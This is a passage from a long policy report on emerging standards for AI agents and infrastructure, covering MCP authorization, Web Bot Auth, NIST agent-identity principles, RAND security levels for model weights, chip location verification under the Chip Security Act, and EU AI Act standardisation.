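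In November 2026 the maintainers also moved to two releases a year, in March and September. Under the timetable announced on the Model Context Protocol blog, new features must be final two and a half months before a release or wait for the next one. Trial versions of the main software development kits follow a month after that deadline. In the last month before a release, the maintainers will accept only critical security fixes and repairs to serious faults.

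Every proposal to change the standard now also needs an automated test before the maintainers can make it final. They use the same tests to grade the official software kits. The Ruby kit passed all of them when it reached version 1.0, according to the Model Context Protocol blog. This testing should help MCP avoid the fate of OSI. But the grades apply only to the kits, and a developer can still use a kit that passes every test to build a server that doesn't require authorization.

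Companies may have a more immediate reason to adopt the new rules. Normally, each employee has to log in to each MCP server and approve its access separately. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) describes an extension, stable since 18 June, that lets a company handle this through its existing login system. An administrator approves a server once, and employees find it connected when they first log in. Adopters include Anthropic, Microsoft and the login company Okta. The extension doesn't help with open servers run by hobbyists, but it saves employees time and gives administrators control, so a company can benefit without waiting for others, much as companies did when they adopted SSH.

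The companies that run the main AI applications can also press server developers to add authorization. Zuplo reports that only servers using MCP's OAuth method can enter the Claude and ChatGPT directories. OpenAI's *Authentication* is less strict. It allows many servers to offer read-only tools anonymously, and asks for authentication where a server exposes customers' data or lets users change something. This distinction is sensible, because a public weather service, for example, has little to protect. Developers who don't need a directory listing can ignore either rule.

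Government has so far relied on advice. The NSA issued guidance on MCP in May 2026, but it does not oblige private companies to change their servers. As with IPv6, the guidance may have the most effect if government buyers write it into their contracts.

### Who decides

Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had set up with OpenAI, Google and other companies, in December 2025. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many shared software projects. Anyone can suggest a change to MCP, and working groups discuss and improve the proposals. A small group called the Core Maintainers helps decide which proposals enter the next release.

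Bucknall and colleagues criticise this arrangement for concentrating power in a few people and companies. They compare it with the IETF, whose wider community has formal ways to hold its leaders to account, though they note that people dispute how open the IETF is in practice. A developer who wants to reach users of the main AI applications has little choice but to use MCP, even though no law requires it. The Core Maintainers' decisions therefore affect many people who had no part in choosing them.

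The Core Maintainers are a small group, so they can act quickly. They deprecated dynamic registration while the IETF was still working on the replacement. A larger and more formal body might have taken years to do the same, or might have spotted the weakness before recommending the method. But the Core Maintainers control only the text and the official kits. They cannot make the operator of an abandoned server turn on authentication, which their own rules leave optional.

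## Identifying AI agents to websites and organisations

MCP's authorization rules apply to servers built for AI applications. Many agents also use ordinary websites, often through a browser. The owners of these websites may not know which agent is visiting, which customer it is acting for, or what that customer has allowed it to do.

Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) uses the example of Ezra, a personal assistant who runs errands for four clients, to illustrate the problem. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* retells the example. If one client disputes a purchase, the shop cannot prove who ordered it, because it dealt only with Ezra. If a bank catches one client guessing passwords, it can only ban Ezra, which locks out the other three. Websites face the same problem with an AI agent that serves thousands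 of people.

Cloudflare reports in *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) that more than half of the traffic to its customers' sites is automated, and Rijo gives a figure of 57.4% of requests in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (2026). TechnologyChecker, also using Cloudflare data, put the bot share at 35.49%. The counts probably cover different kinds of request, since a person's browser fetches dozens of images and scripts with each page and many bots fetch only the text.

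Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that training agents to behave well will not solve such problems, just as driving lessons do not remove the need for traffic lights. They propose shared systems outside the agents, with three functions. Attribution links an agent's actions to a person or company, and can also certify facts about the agent, such as which tools it may use. Interaction covers how agents deal with others, including separate channels for agent traffic and controls that let a person step in. Response means detecting harm and repairing it, for example by reporting incidents or undoing an agent's actions.

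These tools differ in how much they depend on other adopters. A company that can undo its agent's mistakes benefits even if nobody else can, but an agent's ID is useful only if other parties recognise it. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that groups with few resources might start with tools that don't need other adopters. They also expect adoption to be easier inside one organisation than between organisations, which may choose incompatible systems. An ID could show websites only that a real person is responsible for the agent, and authorised parties could get the user's name if a dispute reached court.

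### robots.txt and its limits

Since 1994, website owners have been able to tell bots which pages to stay away from by putting a text file called robots.txt at a fixed place on the site. The file can give different instructions to different bots. Crawlers, the bots that collect pages for search engines and AI companies, read the file, but following it is voluntary. The IETF didn't publish the convention as a standard, RFC 9309, until 2022. It had already spread by then, probably because a site owner needs only a text editor to use it.

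*Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) notes that the file states preferences but cannot enforce them. Sites mostly enforce them by blocking IP addresses, and a visitor wrongly blocked because of a shared address rarely learns why.

Measuring how many AI crawlers obey robots.txt is also hard. A bot normally gives its name in a line of text called the User-Agent, and anyone can copy another bot's name. A request that carries a well-known crawler's name and ignores robots.txt may come from an impostor, so counting such requests can unfairly implicate the company that runs the real crawler. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) announced a system for checking whether bots with a confirmed identity follow robots.txt and slow down when a server signals that they should. Its compliance figures should be more reliable than counts based on names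 alone, though they will leave out bots that hide their identity.

### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth, described in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), identifies an agent by a signature instead of a name that others can copy. The company behind the agent creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and publishes the public one in a file on its website. When the agent requests a page, it uses the private key to sign at least the name of the site it is visiting, the address of the key file, and the signature's creation and expiry times. It sends the signature and this information with the request.

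The site then fetches the key file, or uses a recent copy, and checks the signature. A valid signature shows that the request came from somebody with a key published at that address. The site can allow, slow down or block requests linked to that address, as it now does with IP addresses. The two sides don't need to have dealt with each other before.

The site must look up the key and the address as a pair. If it checked only that it recognised the key, an attacker could name a famous company's address in the request but sign with a key the site already knew from the attacker's own address.

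A valid signature does not show that the agent is harmless or that a customer authorized its request. The simplest kind of signature covers only the site's name, so anyone who sees one can reuse it for any page on that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours and that agents also sign the specific page. Their draft has no way to revoke a stolen key. The company can delete the key from its file, but sites that saved a copy will keep accepting it until their copy expires, which takes up to a day with the settings in the draft's example.

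Signing is harder to enforce for web requests than for email or routes. However many agents sign, a website cannot reject all unsigned requests, because people's browsers do not sign theirs. Web Bot Auth can help a site admit agents it trusts, but the site still needs other methods to detect bots that pretend to be people. The IETF left those methods out of the working group's task.

### Companies are using a draft

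The IETF held its first meeting on identifying AI agents to websites in July 2025 and had set up a working group by November. The group's charter, published on the IETF page *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, set a deadline of April 2026 for sending finished specifications for final review. According to the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), the group published its first official version of the text only on 1 September 2026, over 13 months after the first meeting.

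Some companies already sign their agents' requests. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* records that OpenAI publishes a key file for the agent. The login company WorkOS lists ChatGPT agent among the first agents that Cloudflare recognised by their signatures, along with Goose, from the payments company Block, and two services that run browsers for agents. CHEQ, which sells bot detection, reports that Shopify began signing its bots' requests in May 2026 and that Google followed in June. However, Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* describes only a test with some of the AI agents on its own infrastructure. Amazon offers signing as a preview feature to developers who run agents on its cloud, according to DataDome, another bot-detection company.

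On the receiving side, Cloudflare and DataDome check signatures for their customers. *web-bot-auth*, an explainer on a personal blog, says Amazon's web firewall and the hosting company Vercel do too. Akamai's *The new reality of automated traffic* says the company, a large rival of Cloudflare, is working with OpenAI and Amazon to make the method practical. A few such companies can check signatures for very many sites, much as large networks made route signing worthwhile for small ones. But these sources, mostly firms that sell related products, only list companies and do not show what share of agents' requests carry a signature.

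Agents already use the draft, and some still send the key file's address in the format from an earlier version. Meunier and Major let sites accept the old format but require agents to send the new one, so developers are dealing with backward compatibility before the draft has become a standard.

### Who gains and who objects

Site owners benefit most obviously, since they can limit a bot that makes too many requests without blocking others that share its IP address. Honest bot operators can benefit too, because a signature stays with them when their address changes. Nottingham notes that a small operator renting cloud servers otherwise loses its reputation with each change, and may suffer for what other customers did with the same address.

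For other agent makers, signing may be worse than doing nothing. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked agents and training crawlers on pages with advertisements, for domains newly added to its network. Search crawlers can still enter, and owners can change the setting. Cloudflare's *내 사이트, 내 규칙* argues that an advertisement shows that the owner wants human visitors. An agent that identifies itself is easy to block under this rule, while one that passes for a person's browser may get in. In the critical-mass model, the benefit of adopting alone would then be negative. Shopify instead encourages signing by letting signed agents make more requests, according to CHEQ. If blocking is the more common response, agent makers will have good reason not to sign.

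At the working group's meeting in November 2025, the chairs dropped the planned technical sessions to discuss opponents' wider objections, according to the IETF (2025) minutes. Eric Rescorla wanted to protect anonymous browsing and thought the group should concentrate on bots that overload sites. Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a consumer organisation whose bot checks what prices an anonymous shopper would see. If the bot had to identify itself, the shop could show it different prices. Alissa Cooper doubted that identity was a good guide to behaviour, and worried about well-meaning independent developers with few resources. Gillmor feared that the main result would be a fast lane for rich companies.

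Nottingham, who had presented the original case for the work, agreed that reputation could concentrate traffic in established bots. Any developer can publish a key and sign requests without permission, so the danger to small developers comes from whoever decides which keys to trust. Cloudflare has unusual influence because it employs one of the draft's two authors (the other works at Google), checks signatures for its customers, chooses their default settings, and sells tools for charging bots. Its directory of known bots and agents has more than 800 entries, according to Biometric Update. Many sites could still block a developer who has a valid signature but isn't in that directory.

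*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes an alternative that hides which bot is visiting a website. A bot first registers with an organisation called an anchor, which checks that the bot meets some policy, such as belonging to a registered company, and gives it a signed credential. The bot then sends the website a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The site learns only that the anchor approved the bot, and issues it a pass for a limited number of visits.

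With this system a site could limit each bot's traffic, but it could not identify the consumer organisation's price checker, ban one misbehaving bot, or check whether a particular crawler obeys robots.txt. If registration is easy to repeat, a bot could collect many credentials and escape the limits. Rescorla and Barnes prefer a small number of anchors, so that bots don't need a new credential for every site. That protects small developers from individual sites but makes them depend on the anchors' policies. The proposal is an early draft without much security analysis, though the working group's July agenda gave it 40 minutes, as much as the signature method (IETF, 2026).

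### Finding the person behind the agent

Neither proposal would solve the shop's problem with Ezra, because the IETF group's charter excludes the identity of an agent's user from its work. Meunier and Major also advise against giving each person a signing key, since sites could use it to track them.

On 5 November 2026, Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, the company behind the World ID identity system, proposed Trusted Agent Delegation to fill this gap. It would offer several levels of identification, so users would not always have to give their names. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes one part, a Hashed User ID, which lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. The bank could then block the client who was guessing passwords and keep serving the other three. However, if a user's ID were the same across sites, it would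 allow the tracking that privacy advocates fear.

The two companies are still forming a working group and have not named its members, though they plan to take the idea to the IETF. Both sell products that such a system could make more valuable. But the cost they describe is real, and it falls on the wrong party in the way Anderson and Moore described. The website usually bears the loss from fraud at present, but in a US poll of 2,026 adults by the fraud-prevention company SEON, 65% would hold the company behind an agent responsible.

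### Agents inside organisations

Companies have a similar problem with their own agents. An employee who wants an agent to tidy up a database may give it their password. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* notes that the log then shows only that the employee's account entered the system, not whether the employee or the agent did the work.

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The same month, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper proposing that companies give each agent its own identity. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the centre asked whether that identity should last or exist only for one task, and how companies should issue and cancel an agent's credentials. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards* reports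 that NIST wanted to build on existing standards such as OAuth, and took comments until 2 April. NIST has since published principles but has not yet issued instructions.

| Date | What NIST published or planned |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | Concept paper |
| 27 August 2026 | Blog post on the weaknesses of current practice |
| September 2026 | Outline of a demonstration with software-development teams |
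| 27 October 2026 | Blog post with ten design principles |
| Still to come | Demonstrations, then a practice guide with working examples |

The August post, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), covers shared passwords, access keys that stay valid for too long, and agents that inherit all of an employee's permissions. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* highlights the post's warning about asking a person to approve each action, a common remedy. An agent can ask so often that people click "allow" without reading. NIST prefers to define the permitted actions in advance, much like a pilot's flight plan, and to stop an agent that departs from them.

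NIST received more than 600 responses to the concept paper and used them to write the October principles, published in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, receive only minimal, temporary access, and leave a record that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that today's technology cannot fully meet all ten principles. They came about eight months after the concept paper, and companies looking for tested configurations still have to wait for the guide.

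Inside a company, agent identities can provide most of their benefit without outside recognition, because the company controls both the agents and the systems they enter. Early users of SSH could likewise get most of its benefit alone. Inconvenience holds back adoption inside companies, since sharing a password with an agent takes a minute, while setting up a separate identity with its own permissions takes much longer.

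## Security standards for AI data centres and chips

Giving an agent its own identity does not protect the AI model behind it. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, stored in files that can fill terabytes. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its owner's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), cites reports that training GPT-4 cost $78 million. It estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words).

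Protecting AI model weights depends partly on how companies run their data centres and partly on features inside the chips. Some of these chip features could also show whether exported chips have ended up in a country that is not allowed to buy them.

### Five levels of security

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways to steal AI model weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in. It then defined five security levels based on which attackers each level should usually stop.

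| Level | Attackers | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and company insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software, two independent layers of security |
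| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights stored on a completely isolated network except when serving users, eight layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. A strong defence against one attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere, because a thief needs only one forgotten copy on a poorly protected server.

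The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some also wanted no more than a few dozen people to have access to the weights, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

The higher levels also slow a company's work. One SL4 measure uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Suppose the weights fill two terabytes and the limit is one megabyte a second. That limit would allow the text of a long novel to leave every second, but copying the weights would take about 23 days, giving defenders time to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits would hardly affect normal use. Others thought they would be ineffective and very disruptive.

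At SL5, every answer from the model must take the same time, because differences in timing can leak information. If answers took two seconds on average and up to ten, every user would have to wait ten seconds for each answer.

### Measures that take years

RAND concluded in 2024 that no organisation could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. It expected some of the work to take years, including severe limits on access to model weights, new ways of building data centres, and heavy investment in testing and backup defences. SL4 may also require changes to data centres. RAND advised companies that need a high level soon to start the slow measures immediately, while still completing the lower levels.

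RAND did not intend its levels as a complete standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the first attempt at one for the top level, appeared in May 2026, two years after RAND's levels. AI laboratories and government partners helped develop it over several months. The first revision covers only requirements that companies must plan for years ahead, such as constructing buildings, buying hardware and building up expert staff. It starts from NIST's general catalogue of security controls and leaves a detailed comparison with the Defense Department's rules for later revisions.

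Starting with buildings makes sense because companies are constructing them so fast. The computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. Sites designed before the requirements are settled may need expensive retrofits. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 study, proposes a national effort to reach the top level faster.

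Even perfect protection for model weights would not secure the know-how behind AI models, which an employee can give away in a brief conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes five similar security levels for this know-how.

### What the laboratories promise, and who checks

Anthropic and OpenAI published policies in 2023 that require stronger safeguards for more capable models. RAND noted that such policies often named the attackers a model should be safe from, but did not yet include concrete plans for security measures. RAND's security levels were meant to help provide such plans.

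Outsiders have little evidence of which security level any laboratory has reached. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that laboratories sometimes still keep model weights on researchers' laptops, though this will probably become less common. Keeping weights on laptops falls short of SL2, which allows them only on servers.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. The delay was meant to improve security and alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches human intentions. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic may extend it if progress is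 too slow. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees from improving capabilities to alignment and security, and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

These numbers reflect considerable effort, but it is not clear from them which attackers Anthropic could now stop. A company can repair a lot of software in six weeks, but rebuilding a data centre takes far longer. Amodei considers the delay substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

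That narrow gap also limits how much one careful company can protect the public. A state that wants a powerful model can steal from whichever leading company is easiest to enter and lose only a few months of progress. Each company still protects its own investment by improving security, even if few others do the same. But the public remains exposed until the least secure leading company improves too.

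In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outside experts who have access similar to an employee's and check whether the company does what it claims (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work (Das, 2026, *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down*).

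Practice has so far fallen short of the promise. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the companies have let evaluators in but not given them full access, because it is expensive and they want to protect their intellectual property. Giving evaluators access also carries a security risk, since RAND's SL3 calls for fewer people to have access to the weights. Evaluators could check most of the controls without seeing the weights, but they would still learn where the defences are weak.

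### How a chip can keep a secret

Companies can encrypt model weights in storage and in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to run the model. Someone who controls the machine can then copy them from its memory. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted during processing, except inside a protected part of the hardware that even the machine's administrators cannot read.

The owner of the weights also needs to check that a distant machine has this protection, and can do so through remote attestation. The maker gives each chip a secret signing key. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with this key. The owner checks the signature against the maker's records and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software. If both match, the owner sends the key that decrypts the weights. A company can enforce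 the standard by withholding the decryption key from all other machines.

Most of RAND's experts saw confidential computing as the next big step for protecting weights. In mid-2024 RAND judged it feasible in the near term but not ready for everyday use. It slows chips down, because they need time to encrypt and decrypt data that move in and out. The slowdown is smaller for tasks that involve a lot of calculation for each piece of data moved. Confidential computing also does not protect the weights if the approved software has a flaw that lets an attacker extract them.

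### Locating a chip by its reply time

A chip that can sign messages can also help to prove roughly where it is. In ping-based location verification, a trusted server sends the chip a random number and times how long the signed reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so

d ≤ c·t / 2

where d is the distance to the chip, c is the speed of light (about 300 km per millisecond) and t is the time for the round trip. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. The Chinese mainland is over 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there.

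A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot speed it up, so a fast reply is evidence that the chip is nearby. If the chip were in China, forwarding the message to it from Singapore would add to the delay, and another machine in Singapore could not answer without the chip's secret key. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of the chip's location, because either distance or network congestion could cause the delay.

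Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviews Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, who compared five kinds of location check with two colleagues. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four conditions. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. The researchers still recommend inspections for following up suspicious cases, since ping-based checks have serious limitations.

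Much of the hardware needed to verify the location of AI chips already exists. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, built its location software on the confidential-computing functions of its latest processors. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the policy research institute IAPS, found that software alone could verify a chip's location fairly cheaply.

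| Feature | What it still needs |
|---|---|
| Confidential computing and attestation | Operators have to use the functions in recent chips |
| Location checks by reply time | Software on recent chips; Nvidia was exploring support for two older generations |
| Hardware limits on outgoing data | New equipment around the chips |
| Mathematical proof that key hardware works as designed (SL5) | New design work |
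| A tamper-resistant device specialised for running AI models (SL5) | Research and development |

### How quickly new chips replace old ones

A feature that needs a new chip design spreads only as fast as companies install new chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, total installed capacity will eventually grow at the same rate. Suppose that it already does, that every new chip has the feature from today, that no existing chip has it, and that nobody retires old chips. After t years, the share of capacity with the feature is

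share = 1 − 1/gᵗ

where g is the yearly growth factor. With g = 2.5, the total after one year is 2.5 times today's, and the old chips make up 1/2.5, or 40%, of it. The other 60% has the feature.

| Yearly growth in installed capacity | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 33% | 56% | 70% |
| 2.5-fold | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| 3.3-fold | 70% | 91% | 97% |

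The highest rate comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate for the years since 2022, summarised in *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026). The lowest rate illustrates a sharp slowdown in the building boom. Retiring old chips would raise all these shares.

Sales figures also suggest that AI chips turn over rapidly, whereas shops had much less reason to replace their card terminals. Nvidia's H100 led the surge in AI computing in 2023, but by January 2026 it brought in less than a tenth of the company's AI revenue, while the newer B300 brought in most of it (The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*).

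The calculation leaves out the years a maker may need to design the feature. It also measures computing power, and the share of individual chips with the feature would be lower because newer chips are more powerful. Most importantly, it includes all chips that could support the feature, even if operators leave it off, as many networks did with IPv6.

### The Chip Security Act

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 of these chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to detect when advanced chips sent abroad are diverted.

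Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee approved it by 42 votes to none in March 2026 (The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*). The Senate then added it to its version of the annual defence bill. As of November, the Trump administration had discussed the chip measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them (The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the act in the final defence bill (Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). Congress had not yet passed the defence bill as of 5 December, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

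The Act leaves the Commerce Department a choice of methods. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) listed regular on-site audits, certification by US companies that they still control their chips, and ping-based checks. Eastland describes the latest version as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring. The department could therefore satisfy the Act with inventory monitoring, even though Feldgoise and colleagues found that inventory tools were not secure enough.

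The text that the House committee approved, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and limits it to techniques that are feasible on the day of enactment. Rehman, who has no legal training, complains that this is slower than the original bill and that "periodic" inspections need not be a surprise, so smugglers who know the date could bring the chips back for the day.

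Because the requirement is limited to feasible techniques, makers would not have to wait for a new chip design. A year also seems realistic, since Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes several kinds of check that could be in place in about that time. But if the Act became law in December 2026 and the department took the full year, a feature only in chips sold from then on would not reach 94% of capacity until the end of 2030. Adding software to existing chips could be much faster.

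### Objections from Nvidia and China

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that they could of course do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account.

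Nvidia's own product is better evidence that tracking is feasible. In December 2025, the company announced Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software that customers could choose to install. On 30 November 2026, it said it would require the software for neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The software verifies the identity and location of chips for Commerce Department audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*. Nvidia announced the requirement three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate about export controls, and as Congress was finishing the bill. The timing suggests that a mandate had some effect before it became law.

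The tool still covers only a small part of the world's AI chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* puts the number covered at more than 100,000. Worldwide capacity in January equalled more than 15 million H100 chips, so even if each covered chip were as powerful as three H100s, the tool would reach about 2% of the total. The article also notes that Nvidia has not announced any penalties for customers who fail to comply.

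Nvidia also disputes the need for tracking. In October 2026 the security company Lava found 4,724 Nvidia chips at internet addresses that appeared to be in China, including 374 from the advanced Blackwell generation. Lava warned that an address can be misleading and that the finding did not prove a violation. Nvidia replied that the diversion found in recent court cases was "less than one half of one percent" and that smuggling was "a nonfactor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*. But court cases include only smugglers who were caught, and Feldgoise points out that nobody knows whether the undetected share is closer to 50% or 90%.

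Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises a better objection, that a chip's location is weak evidence of who is using it. A chip in Singapore might serve a US company's customers or train a model for a firm with ties to China, and ping-based checks cannot distinguish between the two. The Commerce Department announced a separate rule on remote access in November 2026, and another bill in the defence package deals with the same problem.

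China's main cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could be backdoors that give the United States access to secure systems. Nvidia denies this. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, says the Act forbids backdoors and kill switches that could disable a chip remotely. But the passage it quotes says only that the Act may not be read as requiring a kill switch or anything else that hinders a chip's function, which does not stop a maker from adding one. Foster also plans a stricter bill under which an advanced chip would need a valid licence before it could connect. Chinese buyers therefore have some reason to fear that tracking will lead to remote control.

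Supporters also argue that tracking would help US chip makers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that officials could approve more exports if they could detect diversion, instead of imposing broad restrictions that push other countries towards Chinese chips. The benefit to chip makers depends on whether foreign buyers accept tracked chips, and the Chinese regulator's questions suggest that some may not.

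### Few owners and few suppliers

Nvidia designed the chips that provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google and Amazon account for most of the rest. If these three companies turned on a feature by default, most new capacity would have it, whereas adoption on MCP servers depends on thousands of separate developers. Nvidia can also make a feature a condition of sale, much as the card networks imposed requirements through their contracts. It has less control further down the supply chain, because a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the user.

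Relying on so few suppliers can also cause delay. An AI company cannot add confidential computing to a chip that lacks it, and the company has little power to demand changes from suppliers while chips are scarce. RAND's SL4 requires an audit of the code in all hardware, and SL5 accepts hardware only from the company itself or an extremely reliable supplier. Few suppliers are likely to meet those conditions soon.

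The largest data centres also have few owners, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and SpaceXAI. They can agree on rules for their buildings more easily than the internet's many networks can agree on routing. However, a data centre sometimes holds the weights of a company that doesn't own it. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user. The owner would have to pay for extra guards and equipment, while the user would suffer most from a theft of the weights. Two large companies can address this mismatch in a contract, which is much harder when the costs and benefits fall on millions of strangers.

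Secrecy makes progress harder to check. Researchers can scan the internet for encrypted websites or open MCP servers, but not for guards, isolated networks or staff vetting. Companies have good reason not to describe their defences in detail, and RAND's SL4 requires them to keep the sensitive parts confidential. Governments are secretive too, and many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of major state attacks they knew of had never become public. Companies deciding how much to spend on security therefore see only part of the danger. Banks could count their losses from counterfeit cards, but a company may not notice that its weights have been stolen, because it still has its own copy.

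## The EU AI Act: a law waiting for its standards

Unlike RAND's security levels, which are voluntary, the European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, is binding law. But it leaves much of the technical detail to standards that committees are still writing. In July 2026, days before the Act's main rules for high-risk AI systems were due to take effect, the EU postponed them, largely because the standards were not ready.

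High-risk systems fall into two groups. Annex III of the Act lists uses in eight sensitive areas, including hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026).

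### From broad duties to a legal presumption

Since 1985, the EU has regulated product safety by having legislators set essential requirements and standards bodies work out how to meet them. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* contrasts the AI Act, which follows this model, with earlier digital laws that did not, such as the GDPR on data protection. Article 15 of the Act requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity, but a developer also needs to know how to test for it and what result is good enough.

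Companies do not have to use harmonised standards, but they have a strong reason to, because those that follow them are presumed to comply. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the authorities then have to prove otherwise. The wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables* limits the presumption to what the standard covers. A company that follows a standard on logging, for instance, still has to show separately that its system is secure.

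The process starts with a request from the Commission to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Expert working groups in their joint AI committee, JTC 21, write the drafts. After internal ballots, the committee opens a draft to public enquiry, when anyone can comment through a national standards body. The experts work through the comments, and the national bodies normally hold a formal vote before CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.

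A published standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. adamleonsmith writes in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that the standards bodies could in theory adopt texts that are "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong". The Commission therefore reviews each standard before citing it. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said its reviewers check that a standard leaves no room for arbitrary choices and that others can reproduce its tests. The European Parliament and member states can still object after the citation.

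### One standard in three and a half years

The Commission has requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The deadlines below come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The dates of the enquiry and the vote come from CEN's *prEN 18286* (2025) and *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The last two dates come from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

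| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission requests the standards |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the first deadline |
| June 2025 | Commission updates the request |
| August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the second deadline |
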